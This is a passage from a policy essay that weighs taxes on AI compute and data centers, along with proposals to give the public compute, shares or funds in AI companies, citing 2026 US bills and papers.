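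For now, a compute tax would raise little compared with national budgets. Renting all the world's AI compute for a year cost $350 to $430 billion at 2025 prices. If every country had taxed that rent at 10 percent, and the tax hadn't changed the rent, they would have collected $35 to $43 billion in total. The US federal deficit was $2.0 trillion in fiscal year 2026, according to Akin.

Even a small tax could pay for supervising the industry, which is one of the purposes Faivre and Cen (2026) suggest in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They note that NIST, the US standards agency, asked for just $73 million for its AI work in fiscal year 2027.

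The tax would matter far more if the argument about compute is right. If compute earned half of today's world output, the same 10 percent would raise about $6 trillion a year. Governments would also need the money more, because they now depend heavily on taxing wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favor of taxing AI by usage, quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of national income:

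*maximum = L ÷ (1 + εL)*

L is the labor share, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink when tax rates rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46 percent of national income at a labor share of 60 percent to less than 10 percent at a labor share of 10 percent.

### Would it slow automation?

Suppose a company pays a person $200 a day for a job that AI could do for $195. A 10 percent tax on the AI would raise its cost to about $215, so the person would keep the job, but not for long, because AI keeps getting cheaper. If the price of a given level of performance continues to fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured, the decline will cancel out the tax in two weeks. If the only progress came from chips that do 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, that would take a little over four months.

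Delaying automation by a full year would require a tax of about 30 percent at the slower pace and 1,200 percent at the faster one. A compute tax would also be a poor way to protect particular jobs, because it would fall on every use of AI alike. It would make a program that helps a doctor read scans more expensive, along with one that replaces a clerk.

### A flat tax doesn't spread ownership

A flat tax takes the same fraction of every owner's income, so their relative positions stay the same. In the table below, three companies own 100 units of compute between them, and each unit earns $1 million a year after costs. The flat tax is 20 percent. The progressive tax exempts income from each company's first 10 units, then takes 20 percent of income from the next 20 units and 40 percent from the rest. Each tax raises $20 million a year.

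| Units owned | Income before tax | Left after the flat tax | Left after the progressive tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $60 million | $48 million | $44 million |
| 30 | $30 million | $24 million | $26 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $8 million | $10 million |

The largest company receives 60 percent of the after-tax income under the flat tax and 55 percent under the progressive one. Ownership changes much more slowly than income. If another unit of compute costs $4 million and all three companies spend all their after-tax income on compute, the largest company's share of the chips falls from 60 to 59.2 percent in the first year under the progressive tax. It falls less if the company can borrow to make up the difference.

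A progressive tax also gives the largest company a reason to split into subsidiaries on paper. Six subsidiaries with 10 units each would owe nothing, so the tax authority would have to trace who controls each company, as a regulator enforcing a cap would.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simple model to compare the main proposals for sharing the gains from labor-replacing AI. They find that a tax on capital, including compute, makes incomes more equal if the state pays the revenue out equally to everyone, but doesn't change who owns the capital. Even if the rate were close to 100 percent and the public got nearly all the income from compute, the owners would still decide who could use the chips.

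A tax on compute would weaken step 6 of the argument, about income, more than step 7, about power. Growiec and colleagues also expect the owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their own income. The distribution of ownership would change only if the tax shrank large owners' holdings relative to everyone else's or if the state handed out assets.

### Who would pay a tax on revenue?

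The best-known American proposals would tax a data center's revenue without subtracting its costs. A data center with revenue of $100 million and costs of $85 million makes a profit of $15 million. If it can't raise its prices, a 10 percent tax on revenue takes $10 million, or two-thirds of that profit. If it can raise them and customers keep buying the same amount of compute, the effect on its profit depends on the size of the increase.

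| Price rise | Revenue | Tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 5% | $105 million | $10.5 million | $9.5 million |
| 11.1% | $111.1 million | $11.1 million | $15 million |

In the last row, customers pay the whole tax and the owner loses nothing. In practice some customers would buy less, so the owner would lose a little.

Whether the owner can raise prices to cover the tax depends on how scarce compute is. The chip in the earlier example costs $3,000 a year to supply and rents for $8,000 because of a shortage. Customers are already bidding as much as they are willing to pay, so the owner can't charge more. The tax takes $800 out of a scarcity rent of $5,000, and supplying chips is still very profitable.

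Now suppose supply has caught up and the chip rents for $3,000. After the tax, the owner would get $2,700, which is less than the chip costs to supply. Companies would stop adding chips until the rent rose to $3,333, so customers would end up paying the tax. A compute tax therefore takes income from owners mainly while compute is scarce (step 4).

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the committee that writes tax law, published a plan for such a tax in August 2026. The plan, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), specifies only a "low single-digit rate". *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Michel, 2026), a reply published by the libertarian Cato Institute, tests a tax of 3 percent of revenue on an example data center that cost $1 billion and makes a profit of $33 million on revenue of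 $220 million. The data center would already pay from 24 percent of its profit in taxes in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80 percent in Santa Clara County, California. The new tax would add $6.6 million, or 20 percent of the profit, bringing the total in Santa Clara to 100 percent. If the profit margin were 10 percent instead of 15, the total would exceed 100 percent in four of the twelve places Michel examines.

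By the same arithmetic, a 10 percent tax would bring the total to 91 percent in Charlotte and 147 percent in Santa Clara.

These figures are a fair warning about low-margin data centers, but they are based on fixed prices. A data center could recover a 3 percent tax by charging 3.1 percent more, and the rent for an H100 rose by about half between January and August 2026. Companies can also normally deduct an excise tax from their taxable profit. At the federal rate of 21 percent, deducting the $6.6 million tax would save the data center about $1.4 million.

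Michel's other objection, that a tax on revenue falls hardest on companies with low margins, matters more for concentration. If one company has a margin of 15 percent and another has 40 percent, a 10 percent tax on revenue takes 67 percent of the first company's profit and 25 percent of the second's. Companies with low costs, such as Google, could bear the tax more easily than their smaller competitors, so a tax meant to restrain the hyperscalers could leave them with fewer rivals.

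### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

Economists usually advise governments not to tax what companies use to produce goods and services. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave the classic argument in 1971. Suppose an insurer can have a person process a claim for $10 or have AI do it for $9. A 20 percent tax on compute raises the cost of the AI to $10.80, so the insurer chooses the person. The state collects nothing, and the economy has used $10 worth of resources where $9 would have been enough. If the state had taxed the insurance policy instead, the insurer would still have chosen the AI, and the state would have collected revenue.

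This is also why many experts want the tax code to treat all industries and methods of production alike. Such neutrality was a common theme in the opinions Thomson Reuters gathered on the American proposals.

The advice has exceptions, and several of them could apply to AI:

- The tax code may already favor machines. Irwin and colleagues argue that governments tax labor more heavily than capital, so a company may choose AI even where a person would be cheaper before tax. A tax on AI could then restore neutrality.
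- Governments can't easily set a different income tax for each occupation. By taxing AI, they can raise the wages of the workers who compete with it. Growiec and colleagues cite their own earlier result that such a tax may be optimal once office workers fall behind manual workers.
- Companies may ignore harm to others. Faivre and Cen cite a paper by Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that a company replacing its workers doesn't count the sales that other companies lose when those workers spend less.
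- The owner may be collecting a scarcity rent or a monopoly profit. The state can take part of that without making production less efficient, as long as it leaves enough to cover costs and a normal return.

Only the last exception is mainly about ownership, and it justifies taxing the rent rather than all compute.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) shows how the best tax can change as AI improves. In the model, AI replaces some workers while others build it. The replaced workers' wages fall, while the builders' wages rise faster than the economy grows. Taxing AI products would distort production, so the tax falls on the builders' wages, and the revenue is paid to the replaced workers. If the aim is only to keep the replaced workers as well off as before, the tax rate rises at first, then falls once the builders earn so much that a small share of their wages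 is enough. If everyone is to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising.

An AI monopolist charges more than competing firms would, so AI spreads more slowly and fewer people lose their jobs, but the economy also produces less. The state can tax the monopolist's profit. The revenue is too small at first to compensate the displaced workers, but later it is enough by itself.

This model is a better guide to the transition than to a world where AI has replaced labor. It assumes that people make the AI and leaves out chips, so there is no compute rent for an owner to collect. Wage taxes also do no harm in the model, because everyone works the same amount whatever they earn.

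According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood's 2026 primer *Public Finance in the Age of AI* favors taxes on consumption during the transition. A consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't penalize saving and investing, but it also lets an owner who reinvests nearly everything accumulate compute almost untaxed. At a rate of 20 percent, someone who earns $1 billion and spends $10 million pays $2 million, or 0.2 percent of their income, while a worker who spends everything pays 20 percent.

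Korinek and Lockwood accept that consumption taxes may fail in the end. If AI systems use much of what the economy produces for purposes other than human consumption, governments will have to tax capital directly.

### Chips, revenue, tokens or profits?

The choice of what to tax, which economists call the tax base, determines who gets the bill and how they can avoid it.

| Tax base | Who gets the bill | What the tax discourages | How companies avoid it |
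|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Chip owner | Owning chips, even unprofitable ones | Undervaluing them |
| Data-center revenue | Data-center operator | Renting out compute, above all at low margins | Using the compute themselves or undercharging an affiliate |
| Tokens | Seller of AI services | Buying AI services | Misreporting tokens or running their own models |
| Profits | Company | Little, if it can deduct investments at once | Reporting profits in a low-tax country |
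| All capital | Every owner of assets | Saving and investing | Hiding or undervaluing assets |

Alberta, Canada, comes closest to taxing companies for owning chips. In 2025 it announced an annual levy of 2 percent on the value of computer hardware in large data centers connected to the grid, to begin by the end of 2026. On $30,000 worth of hardware, that is $600 a year. If the hardware earns 10 percent a year after costs, the levy takes a fifth of the return. But companies can subtract the levy from their provincial corporate income tax, so a company whose income tax is at least as large as the levy pays nothing extra. For such companies, the levy works as a minimum tax and won't do much to redistribute income.

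*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen and colleagues, proposes that governments cap the total production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay everyone a dividend from the proceeds. If a chip had a scarcity rent of $5,000 a year, companies would bid up to that amount for the permit, so the state would collect the rent. Companies would pay before building the chip, which would make the charge harder to evade. Unlike a tax, a cap would also slow automation by a fairly predictable amount. It wouldn't stop one company from buying most of the permits, though, and owners of existing chips would get a windfall unless they needed permits too.

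**Data-center revenue.** A company that runs its own AI in its own data center doesn't bill itself, so the data center has no revenue to tax. The solution in Wyden's white paper is to estimate what the data center would have earned. The estimate is the sum of part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, a year's rent, wages and electricity, and a markup based on the technology industry's typical profit. The company pays tax on this estimate or its actual revenue, whichever is greater. If the costs are $700 million and the markup is 15 percent, the estimate is $805 million, and a 3 percent tax comes to about $24 million.

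The white paper suggests applying this rule to operators with more than $25 billion in data center assets. It would also apply to data centers that provide more than half their services to a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. OpenAI would meet that spending threshold, since it reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025.

The data center's operator, not its tenant, would owe the tax. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity it promised Anthropic, a 3 percent tax on the monthly payment of $3.1 billion would be $93 million. SpaceX might have to absorb that at first, but it can leave the lease from 2027, so it could soon ask Anthropic to pay more.

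**Tokens.** Irwin and colleagues would charge a percentage tax on the price of the tokens that an AI model processes for a customer. The revenue would go to the countries where the customers are, including poor countries with few chips of their own. The tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid taxing inputs, so businesses wouldn't pay it on the AI they use to serve other businesses. That is sound tax policy, but it exempts much of the AI labor that would replace employees. An accounting firm that dismissed its staff and used AI to audit other companies would owe no token tax.

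Sellers could also cheat on their token counts, because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens and some produce hidden tokens while working out an answer. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts for the tax authority. If that fails, the authority would charge a standard amount for each type of model, as Norway has done with oil companies that could misreport their prices. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two, so for now the tax would require these intrusive inspections. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips would avoid the cloud companies' checks.

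Irwin and colleagues prefer their tax to one on floating-point operations because better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to produce an answer, but not the number of tokens in it. But only a fixed charge per token would have this advantage, and they propose a percentage of the price. If the price of a piece of work fell from $1 million to $77,000 in a year, a 10 percent tax would fall from $100,000 to $7,700.

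Growiec and colleagues rank the token tax last for reducing inequality in the long run. In their model, AI software can spread to any available hardware almost immediately, but hardware takes time to build. Hardware therefore becomes the scarce input and receives nearly all the income, so a tax on software raises almost nothing. The price of a real token, however, includes the rent of the chips that produced it. A tax on the whole price would still collect some of the compute rent, so the result is less damaging to Irwin's proposal than it seems.

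**Profits.** Michel thinks the ordinary income tax is enough, because successful data centers will show up in corporate profits and then in capital gains. A profit tax has the important advantage of falling on scarcity rents and other unusual profits if companies can deduct the full cost of an investment at once, which American tax law calls bonus depreciation. At a 21 percent rate, the state in effect pays 21 percent of a chip's cost and receives 21 percent of its earnings, so an investment that only just pays off bears no tax overall.

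The weakness is that large technology companies are good at moving their profits on paper. Irwin and colleagues describe how these companies transfer software and other intangible property to affiliates in low-tax countries. Shareholders can also put off capital gains tax until they sell.

Many American proposals would take bonus depreciation away from data centers. If a company had to spread the deduction for a $30,000 chip evenly over five years instead of taking it all at once, and could otherwise earn 7 percent on its money, it would lose about $770, or 2.6 percent of the chip's price. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that bonus depreciation is neutral treatment, not a subsidy. That is reasonable if every industry gets it, but neutrality between machines and people also depends on how heavily the state taxes wages.

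### The proposals in late 2026

Most of the American proposals aim to raise money or protect electricity customers, and hardly any of them are about who owns compute.

- *Wyden* released a draft bill in October 2026, along with plans to help displaced workers, as reported by Bramwell (2026), in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*. It would tax data center revenue at a rate that is still blank, with a higher rate for data centers that hyperscalers use, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). It would also deny data centers bonus depreciation and three other tax breaks, including the credit for research.
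- *Ruben Gallego*, a Democratic senator from Arizona, has published a white paper proposing a 10 percent tax on data center revenue.
- *Bernie Moreno*, a Republican senator from Ohio, has introduced the RECLAIM Act. It would tax large AI data centers on 100 percent of the value of the incentives they get from state and local governments. A data center that received $50 million in tax breaks would owe $50 million, so states would have little reason to offer them.
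- *Mark Warner*, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* in July. It would end bonus depreciation for AI data centers and make operators report their electricity and water use. Buildings with a high environmental rating could keep the tax break. The Tax Foundation, a research group, estimates that ending it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year, compared with the roughly $700 billion that Wyden's staff expect hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026.
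- *Elizabeth Warren*, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wants to tax the energy that data centers use, with larger ones paying more, according to Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. She had given few details by August, and critics worried that the tax would discourage investment in the grid, NOTUS reports in *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*.

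In the House, Representative Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would also tax the electricity data centers use. Virginia introduced the first such tax in the country in 2026 while keeping a sales tax exemption for data center equipment, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026).

A tax on the electricity data centers use is hard to evade because utilities already measure it, but the tax has to be high to affect the owners much. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If they used all of it for a year, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost $166 million, or about 1 percent of OpenAI's reported cloud spending that year.

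None of the congressional proposals had become law by late November 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills when the new Congress meets in January, and Mayer Brown thinks the bills are unlikely to pass on their own. Congress could attach them to a larger bill, such as the next highway program, which needs more than $100 billion in new revenue. Democrats will control both houses, and Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee.

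Faivre and Cen point out that some tax bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. But President Trump could still veto them. He has suggested "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centers abroad but gave no details, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

Akin expects the limits on tax breaks to have the best chance of passing, because some Republicans support them too. Those limits would make chips slightly more expensive for most owners, but they wouldn't take much of the rent or change anyone's share of the total.

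### What happens to growth if the state taxes all capital?

A tax on compute alone encourages investors to buy other assets. If AI replaces labor, owners of robots, land and power stations may also collect large rents, so a tax on all capital would be harder to avoid and wouldn't favor one kind of asset over another. But Trammell and Patel warn that the heavy taxes on capital they consider necessary would slow economic growth.

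Taxes on capital do less lasting damage as long as production needs people. If investors save less, the economy eventually has fewer machines per worker and lower output, but each remaining machine earns more. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, which depends on how fast technology improves and the workforce grows. In the standard growth model, with capital earning a third of income, permanently cutting the share of output invested by a quarter reduces output by about 13 percent in the long run.

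Under full automation, the return on capital no longer has to fall as capital grows. Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year and its owners reinvest 80 percent of their income, so the economy grows by 8 percent a year. If the state taxes that income at 25 percent and people spend the revenue, the owners keep a return of 7.5 percent. They still reinvest 80 percent of it, so growth falls to 6 percent and stays there. After 50 years, the economy is 18 times its original size instead of 47 times.

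People without capital would still be much better off with the tax. After 50 years they would share a quarter of an economy 18 times as large as today's, instead of having almost nothing. The right rate is less clear. A 10 percent tax would let the economy grow by 7.2 percent a year. It would raise less money than a 25 percent tax for the first 81 years and more every year after that, so people alive now would probably prefer the higher rate and their distant descendants the lower one.

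How much the tax slows growth depends on how the state uses the revenue. If the state in this example invested its revenue instead of paying it out, the economy would grow by 8.5 percent in the first year, slightly faster than with no tax. The state would then own a growing share of the capital, including the chips.

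## Should the public be given compute, or shares in its owners?

Once a state has collected money from the owners of capital, it can pay the money out or use it to give people capital of their own. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare this to the older choice between giving poor people cash and giving them food stamps. They leave aside how the state raises the money and rank the proposals by how much control over capital each would give citizens, from least to most:

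1. *Cash income.* Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone, but citizens own nothing. Their only control comes from electing the people who tax and regulate companies.
2. *A sovereign wealth fund.* A state-owned fund holds shares and pays out or spends the returns. The state can influence companies as a shareholder as well as a lawmaker, and it still gets its dividends if a company moves abroad.
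3. *Universal basic capital.* People hold the shares themselves, along with any votes attached to them, and companies pay them directly.
4. *Capital with a switch.* Each person owns some equipment and has a device that can redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it.

The ranking may not always hold. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic state that used its fund's votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholdings would.

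### Cash or control

The main worry about cash payments is that the government might stop making them. A government that doesn't need workers has less reason to keep paying them, and people who own nothing can't do much to make it continue.

Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose work they don't need. They also explain how that support could last without pressure from the people who receive it. Each taxpayer pays partly because courts funded by the other taxpayers would force him to. In principle, robot owners could keep each other giving to everyone else without any law, by refusing to deal with any owner who stopped. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on that. Tax-funded cash has a milder version of the same weakness, since a few very rich taxpayers could agree to stop paying.

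Even someone who shares this worry might prefer that the state give people cash, because they can use it to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons the state might hand out capital instead. People may save too little because they are used to a world where they can earn a living. Concentrated ownership may be dangerous for everyone, including people who don't mind owning nothing. A large fund can also invest in private companies that small savers can't buy into.

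The second reason seems the strongest to me, because it applies even to careful savers. Someone who sells a few shares to a billionaire gets the whole price, but the entire country bears any harm to democracy. So everyone can have a good reason to sell, even when they would all be better off if nobody did.

### A slice of compute for everyone

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in May 2024 that the state might hand out compute instead of money. Everybody would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", meaning a share of the computing capacity behind a future OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or donate, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024). TechSpot reports that he gave no further detail about this universal basic compute. Restrepo has also suggested treating compute as a public resource.

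An equal share would be small today. If the 31 million H100-equivalents counted in mid-2026 were divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, about 265 people would share each chip, and each person would get 33 hours on it per year. An older count of 15 million gives one chip for about 550 people. At the August rental price of nearly $3 an hour, the 33 hours would be worth about $100 before subtracting electricity and other costs. If Altman's slice came only from the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, it would be worth less than $6 a year.

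The share would be worth much more if the argument about compute is right. If compute earned half of today's world output, an equal share for everyone in the world would pay about $7,000 a year, which would change the lives of people in poor countries but wouldn't replace an American wage.

Universal basic compute would have to give the public a share of each year's capacity, because a fixed number of chips would wear out and make up less and less of the world's stock. Somebody would need to keep buying new chips, so in practice the grant would be a tax on compute owners, collected in computing time.

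Compute does have one advantage over cash, which is that it protects people from increases in its price. A person with $100 can buy 33 hours of compute at $3 an hour, but only 17 if the price doubles, while a person with a claim on 33 hours still has them. This would matter if everyone needed AI to take part in the economy. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2026 policy paper makes that claim and compares access to AI with literacy and electricity.

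Most people would probably still sell their hours of compute. Leading models run on many chips at once, so a small fraction of one chip isn't much use. The hours are also worthless without a model to run. OpenAI could supply a model with the hours, but it would then still decide what the AI would and wouldn't do.

There would again be few buyers, because companies with good models and many customers could pay the most. If people could sell only one year's hours at a time, the outcome would resemble a cap on ownership with unrestricted leasing, where income is spread widely but a few companies direct the AI. If people could sell their claims permanently, income would become concentrated too.

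Russia and Czechoslovakia tried something similar with state-owned companies in the 1990s. Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and a small group of investors ended up in control of the companies. In Czechoslovakia's first round, people handed about 70 percent of their vouchers to investment funds. These people kept a claim on the profits, but some fund managers used their control to strip the companies of assets. Both countries had weak courts and hardly any financial regulation, so a rich country might do better, but equal ownership can quickly turn into concentrated control.

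People who sold their compute hours one year at a time could at least refuse to sell to a company they disliked. This boycott would cost each of them at most $100 a year, much less than a strike costs a worker. But it would also be much weaker than a strike, because a company that needed a tenth of the world's compute could buy it from any tenth of the population. More than 90 percent of people would have to refuse before the company ran short.

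Public computing pools are a more modest measure, meant to help researchers and small companies that can't afford enough chips. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to design such a pool, CalCompute, and to report by January 1, 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work. The federal CREATE AI Act would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since 2024. Sponsors introduced the bill in 2023 and again in 2025, but Congress hadn't passed it by the end of 2025.

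A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the National AI Research Resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. At $3 an hour per chip, that budget would rent about 16,500 H100s around the clock, or 0.05 percent of the world's stock. A pool of that size could help universities study AI independently of the companies that make it, but it wouldn't noticeably change who controls compute or who receives the income from it.

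### Compute with a switch

A switch would come closer to replacing the strike. Because 265 people would share each chip, a workable switch would have to let each person withdraw their own share of its hours, so that nobody could use them. If 20 percent of citizens did this, a fifth of the compute would stop. The company couldn't buy the missing hours from someone else, as it could in a boycott.

Such a strike would do more damage as more people joined, and people could end it by switching the compute back on. This makes it a far better threat than releasing a virus. A switch that destroyed equipment would lose part of that advantage.

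Trammell and Ho include the switch mainly to show how far control could go, and they warn that getting the design wrong would carry immense risks. A hostile government that hacked the switches could shut down hospitals and power grids. A ruler who already controlled the data centers could have the switches removed, and an army would presumably insist on chips without them. People would therefore be least able to use their switches against a ruler who controlled the data centers and the army, though they would have the most reason to fear one.

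The law would also have to stop people from permanently selling their right to use the switch. A company might pay each person $50 a year to leave it on, which would be ordinary bargaining as long as people could change their minds. If they could sign the right away forever, the switch would end up like the Russian vouchers.

### Half of every large AI company

Most current proposals would give the public shares in companies instead of compute. The most ambitious is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. It would impose what it calls an excise tax, which companies would pay in shares.

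The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, explains in *An End to AI Competition?* that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own only half as much of the company as before.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, AI chips and other hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. Companies that also had other businesses would have 90 days to separate the two. Google would therefore have to split off its AI business, but the new company could keep both data centers and models, which the proposals to separate clouds from models would not allow.

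The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. In the earlier example, a founder has 13 shares with ten votes each and the public has 87 shares with one vote each.

| Shareholder | Votes before | Votes after | Share of profits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 60% | 30% | 6.5% |
| Public | 40% | 20% | 43.5% |
| Treasury | – | 50% | 50% |

The founder would lose control. The Treasury could block any decision that needed a majority and would need very little support from other shareholders to pass its own proposals.

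Seven commissioners would cast these votes. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by leaders in Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The commissioners would also put representatives on each company's board to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These directors could pursue those goals even at the expense of the company's profits, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

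Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people, so the arithmetic is correct. But the bill only allows Congress to spend that much, and it leaves later laws to divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care and housing.

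It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The fund would hold shares, and the bill would not allow payments that required selling them. If the companies had to pay the $350 billion as dividends, they would owe their other shareholders the same amount. The $700 billion total is about what the hyperscalers expect to spend on data centers in 2026, and that spending already takes most of their operating profits.

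One of the bill's less noticed rules could slow investment. Whenever a company issued more shares, even to its staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, of which the Treasury owns half, and it sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data center that will be worth $15 billion:

1. The company is then worth $115 billion, and private shareholders own half of that, or $57.5 billion.
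2. The new investors need $10 billion of it to get their money's worth.
3. That leaves $47.5 billion for the private shareholders who were there before, and they used to have $50 billion.

They would gain only if the data center was worth more than twice what it cost. If the company borrowed the $10 billion instead, they would end up with $52.5 billion. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow more and issue fewer shares. Start-ups would have more trouble borrowing than Google, because lenders prefer borrowers with steady profits.

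The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted in June. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have since won 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes.

### Five percent of OpenAI

In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI proposed a smaller version, a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, then pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory." OpenAI would donate shares to help start the fund, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*.

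In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and wanted every leading American developer to do the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* calculates that the stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. That is a one-time gift of about $125 per American, or roughly $6 a year if a fund that held the stake paid out 5 percent of its value annually.

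Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were very preliminary and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a move to win favor with the administration, which was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that, as of June, nobody had settled who would hold the shares or how the returns would reach citizens.

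The shares could also go into accounts that individuals own, which would make the plan a form of universal basic capital. The United States already has Trump accounts for children, which invest in index funds of American companies. The government starts the accounts of children born between 2025 and 2028 with $1,000. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes opening such accounts to more people and allowing the accounts to hold more kinds of assets, even if unemployment stays around 5 percent. Children, young adults and workers whose jobs AI threatens could draw on the accounts when changing careers, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*.

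Berggruen and Gardels make the general case for such accounts in *Universal Basic Capital*. They argue that if wages no longer spread prosperity as well as they did, everyone should own a stake in the technology. An account for every citizen serves that purpose better than employee ownership, because a company whose AI does nearly all the work has few employees to share with. OpenAI's policy chief included employee ownership in a November agenda, as Jolyen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*.

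Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company would commit in advance to giving away part of any profit above a threshold, instead of giving the public shares. The threshold could be 1 percent of world output, which is now a little over $1 trillion a year. A company that promised 20 percent of everything above $1 trillion and then made a $3 trillion profit would owe $400 billion, or about $49 for each person in the world.

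Such a promise costs a company little today, because investors don't expect profits that large. But a company that did earn trillions would have the money to fight the contract in court and to lobby for a law that canceled it. It could also keep its profits below the threshold by spending more on research. The clause could lead people to expect the winner to share, but it would give the public few ways to enforce that.

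### Money, votes or neither

| Proposal | Money for citizens | Votes in the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Cash income | Regular payments from the state | None |
| Universal basic compute | Whatever their hours sell for | None |
| Public computing pool | None | None |
| Sanders's fund | Whatever Congress approves | Seven commissioners vote for them |
| OpenAI's fund | Direct payments, amount undecided | Undecided |
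| Universal basic capital, in index funds | Dividends and rising share prices | Fund managers usually vote |
| Universal basic capital, in separate shares | Dividends and rising share prices | Their own, if the shares carry votes |
| Windfall Clause | Donations, if a company earns enough | None |

Index funds undermine Trammell and Ho's ranking because fund managers, rather than the people who own the capital, get the votes. If universal basic capital put half of every large AI company into index funds, a few fund managers would have the same voting power that Sanders wants to give his commission, and the public couldn't vote them out.

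Separate shares would avoid this, but millions of small shareholders would rarely vote or agree on anything. They might also sell. Sanders's fund would be worth about $20,500 per American, and many people without savings would understandably sell their shares to pay off debts. A ban on selling would keep ownership spread out, but a family facing a medical bill couldn't sell its own shares to pay it. Shares would also have to return to a common pool when their owner died, or the state would have nothing to give to people born later.

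Accounts that people can't sell seem better to me than cash for spreading income (step 6 of the argument), because a later government would find them harder to take away. None of these proposals does as well at spreading power (step 7). Sanders's fund would take control away from founders but give much of it to the government.

### When the regulator is also a shareholder

The main objection to public ownership is the power it would transfer to Sanders's commission. If the five hyperscalers still held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute after their split, the commission would have half the votes over that compute. No single company controls nearly that much now.

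Sanders's bill forbids the commission from coordinating the conduct of competing companies. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, because the commission's directors would all be pursuing the same goals. For similar reasons, American antitrust law stops one person from serving as a director of two competitors.

*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary, focuses more on the risks ownership would pose to the government's other jobs. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the public's shares, and an agency might prefer to buy AI from a company the state partly owned. Presidents could put political pressure on a company and describe it as protecting the public's investment. They might also influence what chatbots tell people about the government, or get access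 to users' data.

Voters could have the same conflict of interest. A safety rule that reduced the value of AI companies by 10 percent would cost Sanders's fund $700 billion and could cut each American's payment by about $100 a year. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that OpenAI made its offer so that the public would share the company's interest in high profits.

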